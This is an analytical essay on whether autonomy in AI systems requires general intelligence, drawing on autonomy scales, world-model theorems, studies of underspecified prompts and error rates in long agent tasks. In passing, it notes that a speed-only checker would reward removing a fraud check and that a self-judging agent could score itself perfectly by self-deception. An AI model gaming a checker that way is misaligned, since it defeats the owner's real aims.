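Russell and Norvig (1995), in the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, whether or not anyone supervises it. A heating timer that an installer has programmed with every public holiday for the next ten years may never need attention, but it has no autonomy in this sense, because its behaviour comes entirely from what the installer entered. No machine can start out completely autonomous in this sense, because it needs some built-in knowledge to act on until it has learned enough.

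*Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), by Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind, gives a similar account. It replies to an article by Brenden Lake and colleagues, which listed the ingredients of humanlike intelligence but left open whether engineers should build them in or machines should learn them. Botvinick and colleagues preferred learning. For them, an autonomous agent builds its own internal models of the world and works out how to use them to make decisions, with little hand-engineering.

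Botvinick and colleagues' main argument is that a system meant to work across many domains will have to learn most of what it needs. Lake and colleagues had concentrated on physics and on understanding other minds, where engineers can draw on mature sciences. But nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating to write into a machine.

Handwriting was a test case. Lake and colleagues had built a program that could learn a new written character from very few examples, using a model of pen strokes they supplied. Botvinick and colleagues pointed to another program that could produce plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once. It also worked on pictures of faces without any change to its design. Lake and colleagues objected that the second program needed extensive training beforehand. Botvinick and colleagues replied that the stroke model also relied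 on prior training, namely the researchers' lifetime of experience.

They were happy to build in very general assumptions, such as that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture, as long as the machine still had to learn the details of each domain.

This argument supports the converse claim for this sense of autonomy. If builders can't write down enough knowledge for a wide range of domains, a general system will need to learn for itself. The argument gives less support to the necessity claim, since a machine might learn for itself everything it knows about one domain but be unable to learn another.

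Language models are hard to classify. Their developers never wrote down most of what the models know about checkout pages, but the models learned much of it from text that other people wrote. By Botvinick and colleagues' standard, they seem fairly autonomous. It is less clear whether they meet Russell and Norvig's definition, because that depends on whether reading about shops counts as a system's own experience.

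### Goals of one's own

Computer scientists have called systems "autonomous" whether or not they choose their own goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, quotes a 1997 definition by Franklin and Graesser in which an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", and a 1999 definition by Wooldridge in which agents act autonomously to meet their design objectives. Only Franklin and Graesser's definition comes close to goal autonomy.

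Goal autonomy requires choosing the goal itself, not just a subgoal. A worker who decides to shrink the pictures on the checkout page is still pursuing the owner's goal, and so is one who guesses that the owner cares more about sales than speed. A worker who decides that the shop should stop selling clothes and become a charity has chosen a new goal.

An agent can also become independent of its designer's knowledge by learning for itself, yet still depend on the designer for its goals. Russell and Norvig call the criteria for an agent's success its "performance measure". The designer usually chooses these criteria, because an agent that judged its own success could get a perfect score by deceiving itself.

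### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its surroundings, taking into account whether these are simulated, physical, or reachable only through people. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals and the difficulty of balancing them. Generality rises with the range of tasks an agent can handle. The table shows their ratings for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, two older language models, and Waymo's driverless car.

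| Scale | Level 1 | Level 5 | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | One automated task, with direct oversight of the rest | All tasks, without oversight or control | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy | Limited effects in a simulation | Extensive control of a physical environment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | One goal, pursued directly | Creates its own goals and interprets underspecified ones | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
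| Generality | One task | All human cognitive tasks | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Of the four systems, Waymo's car has the highest autonomy rating and ChatGPT-3.5 has the lowest, yet ChatGPT-3.5 is more general. But four systems chosen to illustrate different profiles can't establish a trend.

The scales don't completely separate the four senses of autonomy. The autonomy scale combines what a system can do with how closely people supervise it. It also includes how many tasks the system handles, so it partly measures generality. The top level of goal complexity requires an agent both to create its own goals and to interpret underspecified ones. A worker who understands exactly what the owner means by "make our checkout page faster", and has no wish to do anything else, has only the second ability. The necessity claim concerns this second ability, which has no separate level on the goal complexity scale.

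### A thermostat, a chess engine, a coding agent and a new employee

A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees for years without help, and nobody approves each time it turns on the boiler. It has a lot of task autonomy and permitted autonomy, though only for one job. But its manufacturer decided how it should respond to the temperature, and the householder set the target of 20 degrees.

A chess engine can play a whole game by itself. On a chess website it is allowed to make the moves, while in an analysis program it only suggests them, so its permitted autonomy depends on where it is installed. Its independence depends on how its makers built it. Some engines judge positions by rules that programmers wrote, while others learned by playing against themselves, starting with only the rules of the game. Both kinds are built to try to win, and neither can choose a different goal.

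The coding agent that must ask before each edit has low permitted autonomy by design. Its task autonomy could be anything from poor to excellent, and the owner can only find out by letting it work alone for a while. It has learned much that its developers didn't program. The owner sets its goal, though it may choose its own subgoals.

On the first day at the shop, a new employee can finish few jobs without help, and the owner checks everything. The thermostat has more task autonomy and more permitted autonomy than the employee. But the employee can learn things about the customers that the owner never knew, and can ask for a different job or resign. After a year the employee may be running the shop alone, with much more task autonomy and permitted autonomy but about the same general intelligence. This fits the converse claim, which allows for time to learn.

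The table below applies the three claims to each sense of autonomy. The necessity claim is about task autonomy, so for the other senses the corresponding question is whether anything with a high degree of that kind of autonomy must have general intelligence.

| Sense of autonomy | Necessity claim | Proxy claim | Converse claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task autonomy | Plausible for partly specified tasks across many domains; false for a single task, as the thermostat shows | Plausible if the tasks are varied and the system fills the gaps itself | Plausible, since the new employee soon learns to work alone |
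| Permitted autonomy | Implausible, because people can give any system free rein | Weak: people may trust capable systems more, but default settings also matter | Implausible, because people can restrict even the most capable system |
| Independence from the designer's knowledge | Implausible for one domain, as the self-taught chess engine shows; close to true by definition for learning any new domain | Plausible if the system has learned many different domains | Plausible, if designers can't write down enough knowledge for a wide range of tasks |
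| Goal autonomy | Implausible, because a simple program could pick its goals at random | Weak, for the same reason | Doubtful, because a system could do any task it receives without ever choosing one |

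## The argument that filling gaps requires general intelligence

The argument for the necessity claim has five steps:

1. An incomplete instruction fits many outcomes, and the person who gave it wants only a few of them.
2. Choosing among these outcomes takes knowledge that the instruction doesn't contain.
3. Across many domains, nobody can list the gaps in advance.
4. So the performer must draw on broad knowledge, infer what the person wants, and learn what it doesn't yet know.
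5. A performer that can do all this has general intelligence.

The first two steps apply even to a single errand. The argument also depends on the third step because a builder who could list every gap could also write down an answer to each, and the performer would only have to look up the answers.

### Ten gaps in one request

Suppose the instruction "make our checkout page faster" leaves ten independent yes-or-no questions open, such as whether old phones matter, whether the worker may drop the customer reviews, and whether the shop may go offline for an hour. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations of answers. If the owner would accept only one combination, a worker who tosses a coin for each question has about one chance in a thousand of getting the job right.

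A worker who is right 95% of the time on each question does far better, but still gets all ten right only about 60% of the time:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To succeed nine times in ten, the worker would have to be right about 99% of the time on each question. If the worker may ask the owner about five of them, only five guesses remain, and the chance of success rises to about 77%:

$$0.95^{5} \approx 0.77$$

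The result is the same if the owner doesn't care about five of the questions, because 32 of the 1,024 outcomes are then acceptable. The first step of the argument is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems. The difficulty of a vague request depends on how many of its gaps matter to the person who made it.

Real gaps are seldom independent, either. An owner who worries about customers with old phones probably worries about slow connections too. If misjudging one question always meant misjudging all ten, the worker's chance of success would be 95% instead of 60%. If the worker never made two mistakes on the same job, it would be 50%. A worker with a good overall picture of the owner is more likely to get everything right than one who has learned ten separate facts equally well. This gives some support to the fourth step, that the performer must infer what the person wants.

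### Who does the understanding

Weng asks who understands the task. Traditionally, an engineer receives the task, analyses it, and builds a machine to carry out the solution, and Weng regards the two as performing the task jointly. But if the programmers don't know what tasks the machine will face, the machine has to understand them itself. Children are in this position, since parents needn't know what their children will do for a living.

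Weng gives the example of a household robot whose only goal is to do as it is told. Its owner would have to tell it what to do whenever the doorbell rang or a child stepped onto the lawn while the robot was mowing. Programming in advance for every such case soon becomes unmanageable. Weng concludes that autonomous learning is the only practical way to get a general-purpose machine that can deal with many muddy tasks. This argument is about engineering effort, so it suggests that a hand-built alternative would be impractical but doesn't show that it would be impossible.

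Designers also decide what a machine should pay attention to. The designers of a robot vacuum cleaner choose which features of a room its sensors detect and anticipate how rooms differ. If something else matters in a particular house, such as a sleeping baby, they have to change the robot. A system that could work out for itself what was relevant to its goals would need less of this help, and the same ability would be useful on new kinds of task. Some researchers therefore see general intelligence as closely tied to a system's potential for autonomy, even if people still choose its top-level goals. They also treat the ability to handle underspecified tasks as one possible measure of generality, which partly assumes the conclusion that such tasks require general intelligence.

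Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes a similar argument about language models. People supply the training data, network design, training method, problem and prompt. According to Roitblat, the model contributes only gradient descent, a routine procedure that adjusts its parameters little by little to reduce error. People have therefore turned an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one before the model starts. Roitblat concludes that a system that depends this much on people can be neither autonomous nor generally intelligent.

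One of Roitblat's examples is a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, which compared doctors with a language model that diagnosed patients by itself. The researchers had spent a good deal of time refining the model's prompt, while doctors who used the same model wrote their own prompts in a few minutes. Roitblat attributes the difference in results to the prompt and credits the person who wrote it. In terms of the five-step argument, the prompt writer had already filled some of the gaps.

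The example is more convincing than the full list of human contributions. A carefully written prompt gives the model information about the task at hand, which can't be said of the number of layers in its network when the task concerns a particular patient. Weng lists parents, the genome and the childhood environment as the constructors of a human being, and nobody thinks that depending on them prevents an adult from having general intelligence. Roitblat's argument is therefore stronger against a system that needs expert help with every task than against one that needed a lot of help during training but can now work from a casual request.

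François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. For Chollet, such skill is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, which depends on how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its developer had met before.

This is a good reason to accept the third step for unforeseen tasks, since nobody can prepare answers to gaps in a task that nobody expected. It doesn't apply to vague but familiar requests, such as a request to speed up a web page, because developers can train a system on what people usually want when they ask for this.

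### What the world-model theorem proves

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) come closest to proving the second step mathematically. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that an agent capable of achieving enough different goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces results of this kind to Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the older theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, which a device that did the same thing in every state would also do.

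Their own theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent can always see which state it is in.
- Each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state next" or "reach that state eventually", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
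- The agent always makes the same choice when it has the same history and the same goal.
- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The number $\delta$ is its failure rate.

Let $p$ be the true probability that a particular action, taken in a particular state, leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate $\hat{p}$ whose error is no larger than this, provided that $n$ is greater than 1:

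$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent can handle goals with 51 subgoals at a failure rate of 10%, and an action has a 50% chance of leading to a certain state, the estimate of that probability will be within about 11 percentage points. With 201 subgoals, it will be within about 5. If the probability is only 1%, the error with 51 subgoals could be about 2 points, twice the probability, so even a competent agent may have learned very little about rare events.

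The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose the shop owner offers a worker two challenges: send 20 reminder emails and get at most $k$ replies, or send 20 and get more than $k$. The worker must choose one before starting, and a competent worker will choose the more likely one. The owner repeats the offer with different values of $k$ and sees where the choice changes. If the worker chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is six but not when it is seven, the owner can infer that the reply rate is about 35%.

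Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent that generalises to long tasks must have learned a world model, whatever its training method. The exception is goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. They proved that an agent could be perfect at all such goals while its choices revealed nothing about the probabilities of its actions' outcomes.

They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

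*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. It considers agents that perform less than optimally and choose each action from the current state and goal alone. For any allowed failure rate below 100%, such an agent will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it makes competence at every goal an unrealistic assumption. The paper also proves that an agent that does well at goals that depend on one particular transition must have an accurate estimate of that transition, though it may be quite wrong about the rest of its world. For example, a worker could understand the payment step thoroughly and know almost nothing about the warehouse.

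Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything, provided their failure rate is below one half. Oddly, once the agent has made its first choice, wandering at random is an optimal way to achieve the goals in the proof, because taking a long time carries no penalty. The agent can also achieve a goal without knowing it, since the goals refer to the true state of the world. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals referred only to its own observations might do perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

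*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average. But its version of the theorem doesn't show that the agent has counterfactual knowledge, which is knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

These results support the second step when the missing information is about method. An agent that has to choose its own route to a goal needs to know what its actions are likely to do. But the goals themselves have no gaps, because Richens and colleagues wrote them in a formal language that determines exactly which sequences of events count as success. An agent could satisfy every assumption of the theorem and still be unable to guess what a shop owner means by "faster".

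The theorem also concerns a single environment. An agent that mastered the experiment's 20 states would be "general" in the sense of the title, because it could pursue many goals there, but it might fail in any other environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* comes a little closer to the problem of missing context, because it considers an agent that must work out from its own experience which environment it is in.

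*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators. In the theorem, it means only a set of approximate probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that an agent's choices contain information about these probabilities, but they do not claim that the agent uses it to plan.

### Learned defaults

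The fourth step assumes that a performer has to infer what the person wants. A system could instead have a default for each kind of gap. A system trained on thousands of checkout pages might keep the fraud check because such pages usually have one, without inferring what this owner would want. The defaults would come from the training data, so nobody would need to list the gaps in advance.

Many models do have useful defaults. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They included some requirements in each prompt, left out others, and checked the models' answers against both. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time.

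This average combines very different figures for different kinds of requirement. The figure was 70.7% for matters of format, such as putting a summary at the beginning, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. Defaults would produce this pattern, because they work best when the same answer suits nearly everyone and are less useful when the right answer depends on the person or the situation.

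A model's defaults can also change without warning. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that 5.9% of requirements regressed by more than 20% when the prompt didn't state them, almost twice the proportion for stated requirements. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim. A developer who relied on that default would have had to notice the change and add an instruction.

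The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators considered important, so a model that ignored one of these requirements hadn't necessarily made a mistake. If a newer model did score higher, we couldn't tell from the score alone whether it had better defaults or was better at inferring what people wanted.

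Defaults are knowledge that the instruction doesn't contain, so they are consistent with the second step. But they are a serious problem for the fourth, because a system with enough good defaults could fill many gaps without inferring anybody's intentions or learning anything during the job. Defenders can reply that defaults will fail in unusual cases, and the low score for conditional requirements supports this reply. Its strength depends on how many unusual cases the system meets, though, and a system might perform well in many domains while handling only the ordinary requests in each.

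### Asking instead of guessing

Another way to fill a gap is to ask the person who left it. The worker in the ten-gap example needed no special knowledge to ask five questions, and a printed form could include all ten. But to write the form, somebody has to list the gaps in advance. If nobody can, the performer has to notice them itself and decide which are worth asking about.

Choosing the right questions can matter more than asking many. Suppose the worker is right 99% of the time on five of the gaps and 91% of the time on the other five. Without asking any questions, it gets all ten right about 59% of the time. Asking about the five harder gaps raises the figure to 95%, while asking about the five easier ones raises it only to 62%. The worker therefore needs to know which of its guesses are unreliable.

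Detecting a gap in an instruction can be difficult for a language model. One method is to have the model write several programs from the same instruction and check whether they behave differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tried this with ten programs per task on underspecified versions of MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. All ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. On those tasks, this method would have given the model no reason to ask a question.

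When all ten programs agree, they may all do what the user wanted. A model could also notice a gap in other ways, such as by considering what the instruction leaves out. But the result shows that a model can settle on one interpretation with no outward sign that others were possible.

Asking also changes the task, because each answer from the owner makes part of a vague instruction specific. A worker who asks about everything is no longer finishing a partly specified task without help. So a system that asks good questions may be very useful, but it isn't a counterexample to the necessity claim, because it has avoided some of the work that supposedly requires general intelligence.

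### Trial and error against a checker

A worker may find the right outcome without knowing the missing details or asking about them, if an automatic checker can recognise that outcome. Trying all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no answers would take about 17 hours at one minute each. If the checker could also identify the better of two attempts, and the gaps were independent, eleven attempts would be enough. The worker could start with any combination, then change one answer at a time and keep each change that helped.

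With thirty gaps, trying every combination at the same speed would take about 2,000 years, but a worker would need only 31 attempts if its checker could compare them.

The harder problem is building the checker. A checker that measured only speed would reward a worker who removed the fraud check. To prevent this, someone would have to make it test for everything the owner cares about, and in doing so would fill the gaps in the goal, the standard of success and the limits. Trial and error is therefore a good way to find a missing method, but someone still has to supply the goal. It also requires that mistakes do little harm. A worker can safely try a hundred ways of shrinking a picture on a copy of the website, but trying a hundred ways of charging real customers could charge some of them the wrong amount.

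More attempts don't help much if they are all alike. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found that models could not reliably find the intended interpretation in up to 25 attempts per task, even though one correct attempt counted as success. The shortfall was much smaller on benchmarks whose instructions included example inputs and outputs, which supply some of the missing information.

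Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, make the broader claim that learning mainly from samples cannot cope with the "long tails" of real domains, the many situations that are individually rare but collectively common. They argue that a system should instead be able to work out an action's consequences in advance and reject bad ideas without trying them. This is a plausible objection to relying on trial and error, but they argue from general principles and report no experiment that tests it.

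Roitblat gives an example of what understanding can add to search. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners, both red, are removed. A full board can be covered in over 12 million ways, so checking arrangements by hand would be hopeless. But each domino must cover one red square and one black square, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so the dominoes can't cover it. The same reasoning works on a larger board, where a search would have to start again.

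The puzzle is fully specified, so it isn't direct evidence about filling gaps. It is relevant because knowledge can carry over from one task to another, whereas a successful search may produce nothing but one answer. This makes trial and error inefficient across many domains, though a system could still run a separate search in each domain as long as people kept providing good checkers.

### Is the last step true by definition?

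Steunebrink and colleagues nearly state the necessity claim outright. They call general intelligence a necessary property of a system that performs "Work on Command", operates in environments that aren't artificially simplified, and adapts to new situations without extensive retraining. They also require the system to respect safety constraints and be explainable and auditable.

Steunebrink and colleagues use "work on command" to mean responding at once to a change in the task. Their example is a factory system that must stop making one product and start making another, using most of its old equipment and a few new tools. But they define generality of intelligence as the degree to which a system can do this, so no evidence could count against the claim that such work requires general intelligence. Their example also leaves fewer gaps than one might expect, since the new order specifies the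 product and the defects to avoid.

The five-step argument avoids this circularity if we define general intelligence only by the range of tasks a system can do or learn, without mentioning gaps. The conclusion then depends on what "learn what it doesn't yet know" means in the fourth step. If it means that the performer can learn any new domain, the fourth step already describes general intelligence, and the fifth only names it. The remaining difficulty is to show that filling gaps requires the ability to learn any new domain.

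If the fourth step means something more modest, the fifth doesn't follow. A system might handle loose requests in fifty trades, from plumbing to bookkeeping, by learning each customer's preferences and filling the remaining gaps with what it learned about those trades in training. Suppose a customer then asks it to run a beekeeping business, which its builders never considered. Its success in the fifty trades doesn't logically settle whether it would learn beekeeping quickly or fail.

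Roitblat points out that a system can pass a test without using a general method, even if any system with a general method would pass it. Inferring a general method from a passed test is the error logicians call affirming the consequent. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that separate methods become a less plausible explanation as the number and variety of tasks grow. Suppose a narrow system has an even chance of being prepared for each task a tester picks, while a general system always succeeds. Ten successes in a row are then 1,024 times as likely from the general system as from the narrow one.

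That is strong evidence, but it supports the proxy claim better than the necessity claim, because the narrow explanation remains possible. It also depends on the tester picking tasks without regard to what the builders prepared for. If all ten tasks came from the fifty trades, the narrow system would have passed too, and the successes would be no evidence of how the system would handle beekeeping.

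## Autonomy without general intelligence

A system that works in fifty trades but can't learn beekeeping is hypothetical, whereas machines and animals that work unaided in a single domain are common. People often cite them to show that autonomy doesn't require general intelligence. These examples alone can't refute the claim that general intelligence is necessary, because that claim is about partly specified tasks across many domains. But they show how much a system can do alone even when it works in only one domain, and some of their tasks are only partly specified.

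### Working alone in one niche

An insect has more to settle for itself than a thermostat, which has almost nothing. A digger wasp chooses a site, digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with its sting, drags it home and seals it in with an egg. In a story philosophers often tell, the wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance while it inspects the burrow. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and it may repeat this dozens of times. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported the behaviour in the nineteenth century, also found wasps that gave up the extra inspections after a few rounds. The routine is therefore less rigid than the story suggests, although even these wasps were flexible only about stocking a nest.

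AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In each game, only the method was left unspecified. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that mastered Go couldn't play chess, so the training procedure was more general than any network it produced.

Driverless cars have more gaps to fill. A passenger names a destination, and the car decides when to change lanes, how to get past a delivery van blocking the road, and whether the person at the kerb is about to step out. Nobody could list all these situations in advance. Waymo's cars handle them without a driver, but only in areas the company has mapped in detail, and they can ask remote staff about a confusing scene. Driverless cars are a much better counterexample than the thermostat, but all the gaps they fill are in one domain, driving.

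### Tasks that nobody can write rules for

In 2003, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. Their paper *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer, as in record-keeping or repetitive assembly. A task was non-routine if people didn't understand its rules well enough to turn them into code. Non-routine tasks included medical diagnosis and managing staff, but also tasks that most adults find easy, such as driving a truck and reading the handwriting on a cheque. The economists expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make people more productive at non-routine problem-solving.

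Their explanation drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. Programmers can't write down rules that people follow without knowing them, a problem for automation that Autor later named Polanyi's paradox.

Machine learning avoids the problem by using examples. Developers collect inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs mostly match. In 2012 a network called AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from its top five guesses about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next-best system. Nobody had given it a rule for recognising a leopard, but it could only choose among the 1,000 labels when given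 a photograph.

An image recognition task specifies almost everything except the method. A translation task can also lack context. "Translate this email into French" doesn't specify whether "you" should become the familiar *tu* or the formal *vous*, which depends on a relationship that may not be clear from the email. A system trained on millions of translated sentences will pick one anyway, based on clues in the wording or on which form was more common in similar sentences.

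Translation software does the same thing to recipes, contracts and love letters, and a program that can translate a contract may be unable to draft one. If domains were just subjects, such a program would work across many domains and would be a counterexample to the necessity claim. The claim is more plausible if different domains require different kinds of work.

In 2003, programmers could not write explicit rules for driving or translation, but specialised systems now do both. The fact that nobody can write down how to do a task therefore does not show that it needs general intelligence. "Non-routine" described work that programmers could not express as rules, and a system can do one kind of non-routine work without being able to do any other.

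### Longer work from fewer mistakes

A system can also become more autonomous simply by making fewer mistakes. Suppose the shop has a machine that labels parcels. It gets each label right with probability $p$, its mistakes are independent, and one wrong label ruins the batch. Its chance of finishing a batch of $n$ parcels is then $p^n$. To find the batch it finishes half the time, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

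$$p^n = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This is about 69 parcels at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. Replacing 0.5 with 0.9 gives the batch size that the machine finishes nine times in ten.

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

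*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that when mistakes are rare, the length of task a system can complete is roughly proportional to one divided by its error rate. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore lets the system complete tasks about ten times as long, such as ten hours instead of one, without giving it any new abilities.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's measurements of AI agents, with the time a person would need in place of the number of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. If $T_{50}$ is the length of task that it completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

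$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

$T_{50}$ is therefore a half-life: an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task of that length and a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long. The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times $T_{50}$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

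Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, that failing any of these fails the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance at 12 hours, but their measured success rate was above 20%. (Ord gives the predicted chance as 6.25%, which is actually the figure for six hours.)

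In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. A more flexible curve, fitted to METR's data, implied that every model's risk falls as a task proceeds. The curve's shape differed little between older and newer models. Newer models lasted longer before failing because their risk was lower throughout.

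However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind can't show that risk falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure in every hour and the other half carry a 10% risk. The risk within each task stays constant, but the overall risk falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and about 10% in the tenth, because by then nearly all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks.

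Running an agent on the same task repeatedly helps separate the two explanations, because the results agree more often when tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, the risk seemed to rise. Most of the strongest models in the newer release showed the same pattern, but it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics in this single-author preprint. For now, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, seems right to treat independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law.

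None of these models explains why newer agents fail less often. Longer tasks in METR's collection also tend to be harder, so an agent could get better at them by making fewer slips or by learning to do things it couldn't do before.

### Carrying out a plan and making one

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested slips in isolation. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the models only had to carry out the plan.

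Nearly all the models got the first step right. But even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant 99% accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. The models became less accurate as they went. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect they called self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long, error-free histories but still self-conditioned, while Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

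Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude one in about 1,900. GPT-5 could therefore complete about five times as many steps as Claude on a fully specified task.

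In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) later looked at which parts of a long job go wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small model, processed 400 records in a row while counting them and flagging any it had seen before. Across 20 runs it never lost count, but it made more errors about duplicates as it went on, from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of the increase came from duplicates of records it had seen at least 150 steps earlier. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in every run. When Serval altered the count in the model's history, it continued from the wrong number, which is consistent with self-conditioning.

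Better engineering can prevent such slips without improving the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, showing it only the current position and the previous move. For each move they collected answers until one led by three votes. If a model is right with probability $p$ and its mistakes are independent, the chance that the right answer wins by $k$ votes is at least

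$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

At 99.9% accuracy, taking a single answer per move would produce about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Voting until one answer leads by three votes cuts the risk of a mistake to about one in a billion per move, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program could do the same, and nobody would call that program generally intelligent.

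Real work is less like this than the experiments might suggest. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. That resembles self-conditioning, though an agent that has broken something may also face a harder task afterwards. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of the mistakes that started failures were errors of reasoning and planning. A language model classified the mistakes, and a second model agreed with it only moderately about which were causes and which were consequences.

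Choices with distant consequences seem especially difficult for models. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports tests in which models were less accurate at choosing between ways to proceed when the consequences lay further ahead. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy (−0.2 percentage points). A model that made fewer slips would still make errors of this kind.

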